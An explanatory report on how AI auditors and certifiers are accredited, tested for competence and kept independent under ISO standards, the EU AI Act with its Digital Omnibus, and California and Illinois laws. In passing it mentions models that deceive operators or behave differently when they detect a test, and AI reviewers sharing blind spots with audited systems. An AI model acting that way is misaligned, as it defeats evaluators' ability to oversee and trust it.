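The international standards set up three levels of checks, none of which requires anyone to test an AI model. Aprio, an accounting firm that ANAB accredited in April 2026, should check that its clients meet ISO/IEC 42001, which requires, for example, a procedure for assessing how their AI affects people. ANAB should check that Aprio meets ISO/IEC 42006, which requires it to send auditors who know about AI. ANAB's foreign peers should check that ANAB meets ISO/IEC 17011, which requires it to observe Aprio at work.

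ISO/IEC 17021-1 also sets the certification cycle. The auditor first checks whether the company is ready and then carries out the main audit. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a fuller audit before renewal.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds and leaves out

Until July 2025, certification bodies audited AI management systems under the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and any rules their accreditation body added. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules specific to AI, and ISO (2025) intends it for both certification bodies and the accreditation bodies that assess them. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says that ANAB now applies the standard alongside its own rule, although further down, the page still describes the standard as a draft.

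The contents list of ISO (2025) shows that 14 of the standard's 31 pages cover how long an audit should take, with five pages of binding rules and nine of worked examples. Time is most of what an auditor sells. A firm that quotes three days for a job will usually undercut one that quotes eight, so without a minimum, careful firms would lose business. Staff competence takes up about five pages and conflicts of interest no more than one, though ISO/IEC 17021-1 already has rules on both. The standard ends with an optional template for the certificate. A buyer who wants to read the rules behind a certificate has to pay 159 Swiss francs for this standard alone.

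ISO/IEC 42006 covers audits of management systems, so it offers no basis for accrediting an evaluator such as METR, which tests what models can do. The nearest equivalent for evaluators is ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. But laboratory accreditation usually covers specified test methods, while evaluators of the most capable models often have to invent new tests for each model. ISO notes that certifiers can also use ISO/IEC 42006 within schemes for AI products, but someone would still have to write the criteria that the products must meet.

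Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, identify a different gap. Auditors have begun to use AI agents to check other companies' AI agents. In their reading, ISO/IEC 42006 covers who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor's AI shares a base model with the system it is checking or whether the auditee could have altered the logs.

A shared model matters because systems built on it tend to miss the same faults. If the misses of any two AI reviewers have a correlation of ρ, then *n* reviewers are worth only

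*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. That research concerned judges of AI output rather than auditors, so the figure for audits could be quite different. Still, an accredited firm could follow every rule on conflicts of interest and send in an AI reviewer with the same blind spots as the auditee's system.

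### How to recognise an accredited certificate

An unaccredited certificate can look much like an accredited one. A reader can tell them apart with four checks:

1. An accredited certificate normally carries the accreditation body's mark as well as the certification body's own logo.
2. The accreditation body's online directory should list the certification body, and the listing should include ISO/IEC 42001. A firm with accreditation for information security may have none for AI.
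3. The accreditation body should belong to the mutual recognition arrangement, because anyone can set up an organisation and call it an accreditation body.
4. The certificate's scope should include the part of the company that the buyer will deal with.

The directory check is the most important, since a dishonest issuer can copy a logo.

These directories are also the best guide to how many certification bodies are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB's page on the programme gives no total, and a worldwide figure would require adding up the lists from each national accreditation body.

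### Which AI systems need a notified body in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. The company responsible for the system, which the Act calls the provider, must show that the system complies before selling it. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only some providers need an outside party to assess compliance.

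| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied approved standards, in which case it may assess itself |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |
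| General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots | The provider evaluates the model, with no notified body involved |

The approved standards are either "harmonised standards", which European standards organisations write, or specifications from the European Commission. While neither exists, a provider of these biometric systems must use a notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, a public regulator acts as the notified body. This group does not include systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone.

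Most of the listed high-risk uses therefore need no outside auditor. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, does its own assessment. The Commission can make outside assessment compulsory for these uses, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity, so a shortage of assessors is a legal reason to keep relying on self-assessment.

The Act has limited relevance to frontier AI, as the last row of the table shows. Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks, but the notified-body system doesn't determine who may audit those models. The FRONTIER Act would go further than the EU has in that respect.

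### How an organisation becomes a notified body

An applicant goes through the following steps:

1. It applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. It describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it can handle. It includes an accreditation certificate if it has one, and otherwise sends documents to prove its competence.
2. The authority assesses the applicant, or asks the national accreditation body to do so. The officials who decide must be different from those who carried out the assessment.
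3. If satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it is not. The Commission settles any objection after consulting those involved.
5. The Commission gives the new notified body a number and adds it to a public list.

Accreditation is optional for designation in the European Union, but it moves much of the checking to an earlier stage and shortens the wait for objections. The requirements in the European Commission's *Article 31* include independence from the provider and its competitors, liability insurance, and permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI. The designating authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, so it does not compete with the organisations it judges.

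A notified body also needs a legal entity in a member state, unless its home country has an agreement with the EU. An American evaluator could not apply with only a US entity.

Designation covers only specified types of system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced 22 codes to identify these types. Eleven refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to the underlying technology. A body with the codes for emotion recognition and for image and video data, for example, would presumably also need the code for audio data to assess a system that detects emotion in a caller's voice. A buyer can learn much more from these codes than from California's single IVO title, which covers auditors of every kind. One code is less informative because it puts AI agents in a general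 category for emerging technologies.

### What happens when a notified body falls short

The notifying authority must investigate if it has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements. Depending on how serious the problem is, it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate doubts about a body's competence. If it finds a failing, it asks the member state to act, and it can remove the designation itself if the member state does not. The Commission's power matters because a government might hesitate to remove the designation of a respected national company.

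A body that loses all or part of its designation has ten days to tell the providers affected. The authority then reviews the certificates that the body has issued and reports within three months. It must order the body to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have granted. The remaining certificates don't lapse automatically:

| What happened to the notified body | What happens to its properly issued certificates |
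|---|---|
| It chose to stop this work | They can last another nine months if another notified body accepts responsibility in writing |
| The authority suspended or restricted it | They stay valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem, or if it halts new certificates and someone competent keeps monitoring the old ones |
| The authority withdrew its designation | They last nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes over at once. Extensions are possible |

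These rules protect companies that bought a certificate in good faith, but they often depend on a second notified body with the right scope and spare capacity. If only one body were designated for emotion recognition, withdrawing its designation could leave every provider of such systems without a valid certificate. The regulator would therefore be under pressure to let a poor assessor keep its designation.

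The Act also makes it harder for providers to shop around for a lenient assessor. Unlike California's laws, it requires a notified body that refuses or withdraws a certificate to tell the other notified bodies, so they will know if a rejected provider applies to them.

Certificates last up to five years for regulated products and four for biometric systems. These are long periods for AI, since Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within weeks. A substantial change to the system triggers a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. The protection against outdated certificates therefore depends heavily on how broadly notified bodies let providers describe future changes.

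### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed those rules because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk uses, including biometrics | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
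| Deadline for notified bodies under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act | None | January 28, 2028 |

The Omnibus kept the AI Act's basic designation procedure but made it easier for organisations that already assess products. A medical-device assessor, for instance, can make one application and go through one assessment for both laws if the medical-device law allows it. One AI Act designation then covers every listed product law for which the organisation is designated. The Omnibus also removed machinery from this system and left AI requirements for machinery to the machinery law.

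Existing product assessors can check AI in the meantime if their current designation already covered certain points of independence and competence, but it is unclear for how long. The preamble to the Omnibus gives them 18 months from July 27, 2026, which would end about six months before the requirements for regulated products begin. The binding article requires them only to apply by January 28, 2028, and doesn't specify what happens while an application is pending. Articles take precedence over preambles in EU law, so pending applicants can probably continue, but a manufacturer planning a 2028 launch would be taking a risk by relying on that.

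The Commission's AI Office is now generally responsible for any compulsory outside assessment of a high-risk system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs poorly. The provider still pays the notified body directly. In other cases, biometric providers can choose any notified body, but in these cases the Commission apparently chooses, which would remove much of the body's incentive to please the provider.

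### Who has been designated so far

Probably very few bodies, and possibly none, had been designated under the AI Act by late 2026. In October, Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* named seven organisations that were offering or developing AI assessment services, but described none of them as a notified body under the Act. Readers can check the number on the Commission's public list.

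The delay came about partly because governments were slow to set up the national authorities that the Act relies on, as the preamble to the European Union's Omnibus acknowledges. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reports that Germany's upper house cleared the national law for applying the Act only in July. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, warned in May that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. On that timetable, medical-device assessors would have about a year and a half to get designated and assess every affected device. Team-NB's members would benefit from a longer transition, but the slow appointment of authorities supports their concern.

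DEKRA, a German testing company, has come closer to designation than most. In March 2026 the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited it to assess all three types of biometric system. DEKRA still needed a notifying authority to put it forward, although its announcement that it was now "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems (DEKRA, 2026) makes it sound already designated. Seven months later, it had not announced that any authority had put it forward.

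The British Standards Institution (BSI) is also still waiting for designation. On October 14, 2026, it launched a pilot assessment of high-risk biometric systems. The pilot follows the AI Act's procedure and reviews the provider's technical documents, quality management and, where relevant, models and datasets. BSI says a successful provider will receive a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which is the Act's name for the document that a notified body issues. Until BSI is designated, however, its assessment helps a provider prepare but doesn't satisfy the law.

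The pilot could still be worth buying, because a provider can find and fix problems well before December 2027. Longer-term demand is less certain, because if harmonised standards for biometric systems arrive before that date, providers that follow them fully can assess their own systems. BSI may then be designated for assessments that many of its customers no longer have to buy.

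## How experience and competence are tested

Customers can learn little about an auditor's ability from an entry on California's register. They are supposed to learn more from designation or accreditation, but that works only if someone can distinguish capable auditors from those who just look capable. There are seven common ways to try to do this.

| Test | What it measures | Cost to a new entrant | How to pass without real skill |
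|---|---|---|---|
| Years of practice | Time spent in a job | Waiting, which money can't shorten | Spend the years on routine work |
| Number of past audits | Familiarity with the process | Finding clients who will accept a beginner | Do many small, easy audits |
| Examination | Knowledge, and some reasoning | A fee and study time | Memorise the material, or cheat |
| Named qualification | Whatever its issuer tested, perhaps long ago | Years for an accountancy licence, days for a short course | Hold a qualification from a neighbouring field |
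| Combined skills of a team | Whether the group covers every subject | Hiring or contracting specialists | List experts who do little of the work |
| Demonstration on a test case | Performance in a real or simulated audit | Staff time, and sometimes a willing client | Send the best team, or learn the case in advance |
| Review of methods | The quality of the plan | Writing the methods up and disclosing them | Copy a good plan that the staff can't carry out |

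Years of experience and past audits are the easiest criteria to check, because an official can count them without knowing anything about AI, but they work badly in a young field. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so a rule requiring four years of auditing against it would disqualify everyone until December 2027.

The old standard for information security certification bodies, ISO/IEC 27006, required auditors to have four years of workplace experience. The 2024 edition requires university-level education or training, and experience that is "sufficient" for the job. European Accreditation, Europe's network of accreditation bodies, was then asked whether six months or a year would be enough. According to its *ISO/IEC 27006-1 vs ISO/IEC 27006* (2025), there is no set limit, and each certification body decides, provided it can show that its auditors are competent. This lets in capable people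 with little experience, but it also lets a firm that saves money by hiring juniors propose its own minimum, which assessors then have to argue case by case.

Demonstrations come closest to measuring an auditor's skill. The start-up AIUC watched Sensiba audit a client before giving the firm full status, and accreditation bodies also watch real audits. But because nobody knows how many faults a real client has, observers can judge the auditors' procedure but not how many faults they missed.

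A test case with enough planted faults would solve that problem. Suppose a skilled team has an 80% chance of finding each fault, a weak team has a 40% chance, and a team must find 60% of the faults to pass. If finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another, 94% of skilled teams and 32% of weak ones would pass a case with five faults. With 20 faults, 99% of skilled teams and 6% of weak ones would pass. But building a realistic AI system with 20 hidden faults would be expensive, and the case would lose its value once the details leaked.

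### Certifying individual auditors

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. It applies to every profession, so it doesn't list what an AI auditor should know. The certifier studies what the job involves, builds an assessment around it, and later checks that certificate holders are still competent. An accreditation body can assess the certifier.

ANAB has accredited TRECCERT, a company that certifies people in information security and AI governance. TRECCERT says its "lead auditor" and "lead implementer" certifications for ISO/IEC 42001 are the first for that standard to receive such accreditation anywhere. Candidates can take them online with a remote proctor, at a standard price of €699 each.

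ANAB has accredited Aprio to certify companies and TRECCERT to certify people. To work on accredited company certificates, a newly certified lead auditor must still join or contract with a body like Aprio, which decides how much the qualification counts.

Almost any entrant can afford the €699 certificate, and it is some evidence that the holder understands ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard covers how a company manages AI, so the certificate doesn't show that the holder could discover whether a model deceives its operators. AI models can also now answer most written questions, so the result of a remote exam depends heavily on the proctor catching candidates who use them.

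### What the laws and standards require

The table compares competence clauses from five sources: the enacted text of AB 1405 on CalMatters, the enacted text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 from ISO/IEC (2025), and Article 31 of the EU's AI Act. None of these clauses specifies a number of years of experience.

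| Rule | Key wording | Minimum years | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | The people assigned must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit" | None | The auditor itself |
| SB 813 | "Employing or otherwise engaging personnel with sufficient technical expertise" | None | California's Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including "experience employing or contracting with" experts in frontier-model safety | None | The developer that hires the auditor |
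| ISO/IEC 42006, clause 7.1 | The certification body "shall define the competence requirements for each certification function" | None | The certification body, then its accreditation body |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Staff with "experience and knowledge relating to the relevant types of AI systems" | None | The member state's notifying authority |

AB 1405's competence clause applies to each audit, not to registration, so the agency doesn't check a team's skills before the team starts work. The skills needed depend on the audit's scope, so a weak team can comply by choosing a narrow scope. Licensed accountants satisfy the clause by following their profession's standards, which have their own competence requirement. The agency can adopt further professional standards on competence, so California could introduce a minimum number of years of experience by regulation.

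SB 813 doesn't define "sufficient", so the agency must do so in the criteria it publishes. How strict the test is will depend mainly on that definition. The phrase "otherwise engaging" lets an applicant rely on contractors. Article 31 of the EU AI Act is stricter, requiring a notified body to have enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff permanently available.

The Illinois wording requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts, but doesn't say that those experts must work on the audit, so a firm that once hired a frontier-safety researcher for an unrelated project could claim to qualify. The general requirement of "demonstrated competence" should prevent the worst abuses, but no agency approves the auditor in advance.

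Illinois relies more on disclosure after the audit. The lead auditor must sign a report that names the people involved and describes the methods they used and the information they reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a copy, with appropriate redactions. Outsiders could use these reports to spot an unqualified team, unless the redactions cover the names and methods.

#### The detail in ISO/IEC 42006

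The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 is the most detailed of the five. It divides certification work into three functions: choosing the audit team and setting the time it needs, carrying out the audit, and reviewing the result and deciding on the certificate. It then lists six areas of knowledge:

- general requirements for AI management systems
- the relevant standards and certification schemes
- legal obligations
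- AI terminology, methods and tools
- the client's business sector
- the client's products, processes and organisation

For most combinations of function and area, the certification body must define what its staff need to know and how deeply. It must also set criteria for the client's "technical area", which can be a type of AI, such as image recognition, or a use, such as fraud detection. Experience with chatbots therefore shouldn't automatically qualify a team to audit a maker of automated vehicles. According to a note in the draft, a group can supply the necessary skills between them, since one person may not have them all.

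BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the specific competence criteria to the certification market being new. Certification bodies also have the least basis for setting their own criteria in a new market. Two accredited bodies could both cover all six areas and still differ greatly in how much they expect an auditor to know about AI.

The July 2025 edition of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) has a separate clause, 7.2.2, on how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience. The free preview omits the clause's wording, so readers have to buy the standard to check whether it adds a minimum number of years of experience.

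Even the vaguest of these rules goes further than New York City's law on automated hiring tools. That law requires a bias audit by an independent auditor but, as *Auditors have a role in Canadian AI governance initiatives* points out, doesn't explain how to determine whether the auditor is qualified.

### Two applicants

A hypothetical nonprofit has 12 staff, nine of whom test frontier models. Developers respect its evaluations, but it has carried out only two formal audits of whether a company followed its own rules. A hypothetical accounting firm has done 400 such audits and holds a California licence. Two of its employees have tested a language model, and it has never hired a specialist in frontier safety. These are the likely results if both apply today:

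| Rule | The nonprofit | The accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Can register, but needs an experienced auditor on the team for anything beyond a narrow scope | Can register, and satisfies the clause by following accountancy standards |
| SB 813 | Probably passes on expertise and methods | Probably fails until it engages specialists and develops credible tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | Has employed the right experts, but may struggle to show competence from two audits | Can show competence in auditing, but has no experience of employing the right experts |
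| ISO/IEC 42006 | Probably fails, because testing models covers only part of the required knowledge | Probably passes after adding some AI specialists |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Fails unless it knows the relevant type of system and adds legal and administrative staff | Fails until it has permanent technical staff for that type of system |

The nonprofit does best under SB 813, which focuses on assessing the risks of AI systems, and the accounting firm does best under ISO/IEC 42006, which focuses on auditing an organisation. These are different jobs, so the opposite results are reasonable. Article 31 suits neither applicant well. For example, the nonprofit's experience with frontier models would count for little if it wanted to assess emotion recognition.

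The Illinois law is the hardest case because it requires both kinds of skill. James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times that it describes "a profession that does not exist". They expect accounting firms to hire technical staff easily enough but struggle to fit frontier-model expertise into their audit methods. They say evaluation labs have the expertise but don't do compliance audits, and that many have research relationships with developers, which they say the law forbids. That overstates the law, which bars a financial interest between auditor and developer. An unpaid research collaboration may not create one.

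The two applicants could solve most of their problems by working together. The accounting firm would plan the audit, keep the records and sign the report, while the nonprofit would test the models and examine the technical safeguards. AB 1405's wording about collective skills allows this, and the Illinois law mentions contracting with experts.

The ISO/IEC draft requires knowledge of AI methods not only from the auditors but also from the people who choose the team and those who review its report. AB 1405 and the Illinois law have no explicit equivalent. An accounting partner with no technical background could therefore sign off on the nonprofit's findings without being able to tell whether its tests were any good.

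### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, a broad term that includes auditing:

1. Certify or register individual practitioners.
2. Certify the processes they use, such as a method for testing a system for bias.
3. Accredit the firms that employ them.

Registration here is stricter than in California, because the registering body would assess each person's skills, knowledge and experience against a professional standard.

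The government chose to start with individuals because it worried that certifying processes would be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, Common Criteria certification takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has put many firms off. Certifying a process could also suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't. Accreditation seemed promising, but there were too few standards for accredited firms to work to.

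The objection about the lack of agreement also applies to certifying people, because someone has to decide which exam answers are correct. The roadmap partly acknowledges this by warning that a regulated professional body and standard might be premature, and by putting a code of ethics and a skills framework first.

Progress since the roadmap has been slow. In June 2026, nine months after it was published, the government set up a consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports an initial term of one year and lists members including the British Standards Institution, the Ada Lovelace Institute and UKAS, the national accreditation body. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year work should produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for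 registering practitioners. The consortium will also consider whether the profession should eventually use certification or registration.

BCS had called for a register before the government put it in charge, and as a membership body it could benefit from running one. The group also includes the accreditation service and an independent research institute, which should provide some check on that interest.

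techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, which came out after the consortium had started work, describes delivery of the roadmap as "well underway". The consortium's first year doesn't end until mid-2027, however, and British buyers still have no national register of AI auditors to consult. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) expects auditing to be the first specialism to get a professional certification. Work on firms has continued separately, with UKAS developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

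#### The shortage of auditors

The roadmap estimates that more than 524 companies in Britain work in AI assurance and that the sector employs about 12,500 people, or roughly 24 per company. These figures cover many kinds of assurance work, and third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. Far fewer people, such as METR's small staff, can test the most capable models.

British firms, especially small ones, told the government that they struggle to recruit and keep people with the right mix of skills. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, as well as the client's sector. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. People who want to enter the field have no clear route.

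The same research found that people who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while those who assess AI systems need deeper technical knowledge. A single exam for "AI auditors" would probably serve both groups badly. It would also favour large firms, which can spread training costs over many clients and more easily absorb the loss of some trainees to competitors.

### Should the rules require more experience?

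*Auditors have a role in Canadian AI governance initiatives* argues that governments need to set competence thresholds for auditors if the public is to trust them. A minimum number of years or past audits is the simplest threshold to enforce, because officials don't have to debate whether an applicant's expertise is sufficient and an applicant with good lawyers gets no advantage.

Formal auditing also involves skills that even highly skilled technical staff may lack. An evaluator might test a model thoroughly but never confirm that it is the version the company released. An experienced auditor would ask for the deployment records, check a sample of them and document the evidence so that someone else could repeat the work. Experience may also help an auditor resist a client's request for a softer finding, although a long relationship with the client can make this harder.

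The objection to a strict experience rule is that it would shut out many of the few people who can test frontier models. Most have worked in the field for only a few years because it barely existed before then. Twenty years of checking access controls doesn't teach an auditor to notice that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. If the rule counted only audits of frontier developers, nobody could qualify to do the first one. Counting any audit would admit the accounting firm in the example and reject the nonprofit, even for work that consisted mainly of testing models.

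The reply is persuasive for technical work but doesn't show that experience is unnecessary. A better rule would require each team to include someone with substantial experience of formal audits, and would test the technical staff on a realistic case. Supervised audits could let newcomers build a record, much as AIUC's provisional status did for Sensiba. The 12-person nonprofit could comply by hiring one senior auditor. The accounting firm would probably need to bring in several technical specialists, which is appropriate if it wants to judge the safety of frontier models.

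## Independence rules and who pays the auditor

Even a skilled auditor may have reasons to leave a serious fault out of the report, because the auditee usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see. California, Illinois, the EU and the ISO standards all let the auditee pay, but their independence rules ban particular relationships that might make an auditor lenient.

### Financial stakes and self-review

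California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to turn down a covered audit if they have a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that could reasonably be expected to affect their objectivity. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest, according to the enacted text on CalMatters.

An auditor that owns a large share of the company it audits would almost certainly fail this test. Shares owned by the auditor's employees are a harder case, because the law's definition of an auditor can cover a whole corporation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some people with the right skills will come from AI companies and usually have to wait before selling their shares.

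Illinois bars a financial interest between the auditor and the developer. The ban can't cover the audit fee, because developers hire their auditors under the Illinois law, but it may also leave out other commercial ties that California's AB 1405 covers. For example, if Accenture wanted to sell Anthropic a covered audit in California, it would need a good argument that the two companies' billion-dollar partnership to test Anthropic's models doesn't affect its objectivity.

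Auditors also have a stake in their own past work, since reporting a fault there would embarrass them. AB 1405 bans audits of anything the auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". The word "materially" permits minor help, and an auditor may sell unrelated consulting unless that breaks the general test. Repeat audits could still create a conflict, because an auditor's report must suggest ways to fix deficiencies where appropriate, and a year later the same auditor may have to judge the fixes it suggested. The auditor can reduce this conflict by stating what a fix must achieve and leaving the design to the auditee.

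ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, is stricter and bars them from selling any consultancy on management systems. If a certification body has carried out a client's internal audits, waiting at least two years before certifying that client is an accepted safeguard under the standard. The standard allows clients to pay for their own certification, although it describes this as a potential threat to impartiality.

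Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which is not specific to AI, requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. AB 1405 does not limit how long an auditor can work with the same company. It also has no explicit ban on selling services after an audit, so an auditor in California could write a lenient report and win a consulting contract from the same company a month later.

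### Staff who change sides

Former employees of the auditee may go easy on old colleagues, or on decisions they made themselves. To address this, AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone whom the auditee employed in the previous 12 months "in a position involving material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject matter". Someone who left 13 months ago can take part, as can someone who left an unrelated sales job last week. The firm can still do the audit with other staff.

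The law is weaker on moves from auditor to auditee. People working on an audit may not "seek, solicit, negotiate for, or accept employment with the auditee" during the audit, but they can start talking about a job the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months, overriding California's law against non-compete agreements, but legislators dropped the waiting period.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for AI company staff who become auditors and for auditors who go to work for companies they have audited. The second is the missing one, and it may matter more, because the hope of a job offer is strongest while the auditor is deciding what to report. But AI companies employ many of the people who can test frontier models, and some of those people would refuse audit work if it barred them from such jobs for a year. A ban that covered only the lead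 auditor and others with a final say over the findings would deter fewer of them.

### Fees that depend on the result

SB 813, as enacted, lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but prohibits terms that "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". Article 37 has a similar ban. AB 1405 does not explicitly ban such terms, but a bonus for a clean report would probably count as a financial interest under its general test.

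The limit to market rates supports the ban, because otherwise a company could offer an unusually generous flat fee to an auditor with a lenient reputation. The ban also stops payments that would encourage thoroughness, such as a developer offering an IVO $50,000 for each serious fault it confirmed. The ban doesn't affect the most common link between an auditor's findings and its income, which is that satisfied clients hire the auditor again.

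### Access, publication and reliance on one client

A developer can influence an auditor's report without paying the auditor. Brundage and colleagues found that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs.

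SB 813 requires the state to consider whether an IVO reaches its conclusions free from the assessed company's control. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose material gaps in their access but gives them no right to further access. It also lets the auditee keep the report private by contract, whereas Illinois requires publication, with redactions. Article 37 is stronger on access, since platforms must open relevant data and premises to the auditor and may not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

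More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The signers also want developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder to punish a critical evaluator by shutting it out, because the others could report the same problem.

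Good access also depends on whether employees feel able to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, CNBC reports. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct, but has no equivalent protection for the auditee's employees who talk to the auditor.

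Neither California law limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. SB 813 forbids "operational or management dependence", and IVOs must report changes in funding that affect their independence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to evaluate their sources of income and show that financial pressure doesn't compromise their impartiality. International ethics rules for financial auditors are more specific and require extra safeguards when a listed client regularly provides more than 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below that level. There are only a few frontier developers, so a firm that specialised in auditing them could hardly stay below 15%.

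### When leniency pays

A simple model shows what these rules can achieve. An auditor that has found a serious fault gains financially from hiding it when

*V* > *p* × *L*

where *V* is the value of keeping the client, *p* is the chance of being caught, and *L* is the loss if caught.

Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year in profit from a client. It expects to keep the client for five more years if it hides the fault and to lose the client immediately if it doesn't, so *V* is $1.5 million. Hiding the fault carries a 5% chance of being caught and losing $20 million in business, fines and damages, which is an expected loss of $1 million. The auditor therefore expects to gain $500,000 by hiding the fault. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

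| Situation | *V* | *p* | *L* | Expected loss | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.5 million | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| The client adds a $1 million bonus for a clean report | $2.5 million | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| A regulator repeats some audits | $1.5 million | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | Honesty |
| A caught auditor also loses a valuable licence | $1.5 million | 5% | $40 million | $2 million | Honesty |
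| The law gives auditors immunity from lawsuits | $1.5 million | 5% | $12 million | $0.6 million | Leniency |
| The state assigns the auditor | $0.2 million | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | Honesty |

Banning result-dependent fees removes the bonus but leaves the auditor's original incentive to be lenient. In this example, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of being caught exceeded 7.5%. AB 1405's misconduct reports, protection for auditors' employees and ten-year record-keeping should all raise that chance, though nobody knows by how much. The FRONTIER Act would raise it further through repeat assessments, but its immunity would reduce the auditor's loss if caught.

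Limits on staff moves and on selling other services reduce *V* because they leave the client with less to offer. Article 37's ten-year limit also reduces it, because an auditor in its tenth year has no future audit fees to lose. The look-back and the ban on self-review mostly address the fact that people find it hard to judge their own or their friends' work fairly, which the model leaves out.

The model also assumes that auditors care only about money, but many don't, especially at nonprofits that exist to reduce AI risk. Still, *V* can include access to an AI model as well as fees, and auditors under the pressure that Saurous described can soften a report's wording without deciding to hide a fault.

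### Who could pay instead

Changing who pays the auditor does little for independence if the developer still chooses the auditor, because even an auditor paid from a neutral fund would lose work by annoying the developers who select it. The main options differ in who pays and who chooses.

The company being audited usually pays the auditor. This puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, and funding grows with demand for audits. The main weakness is auditor shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to give it a good result. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. They also urge researchers and policymakers to explore other ways of paying auditors urgently. Several contributors to their paper work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that such rules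 would restrict, which makes the proposals a little more credible.

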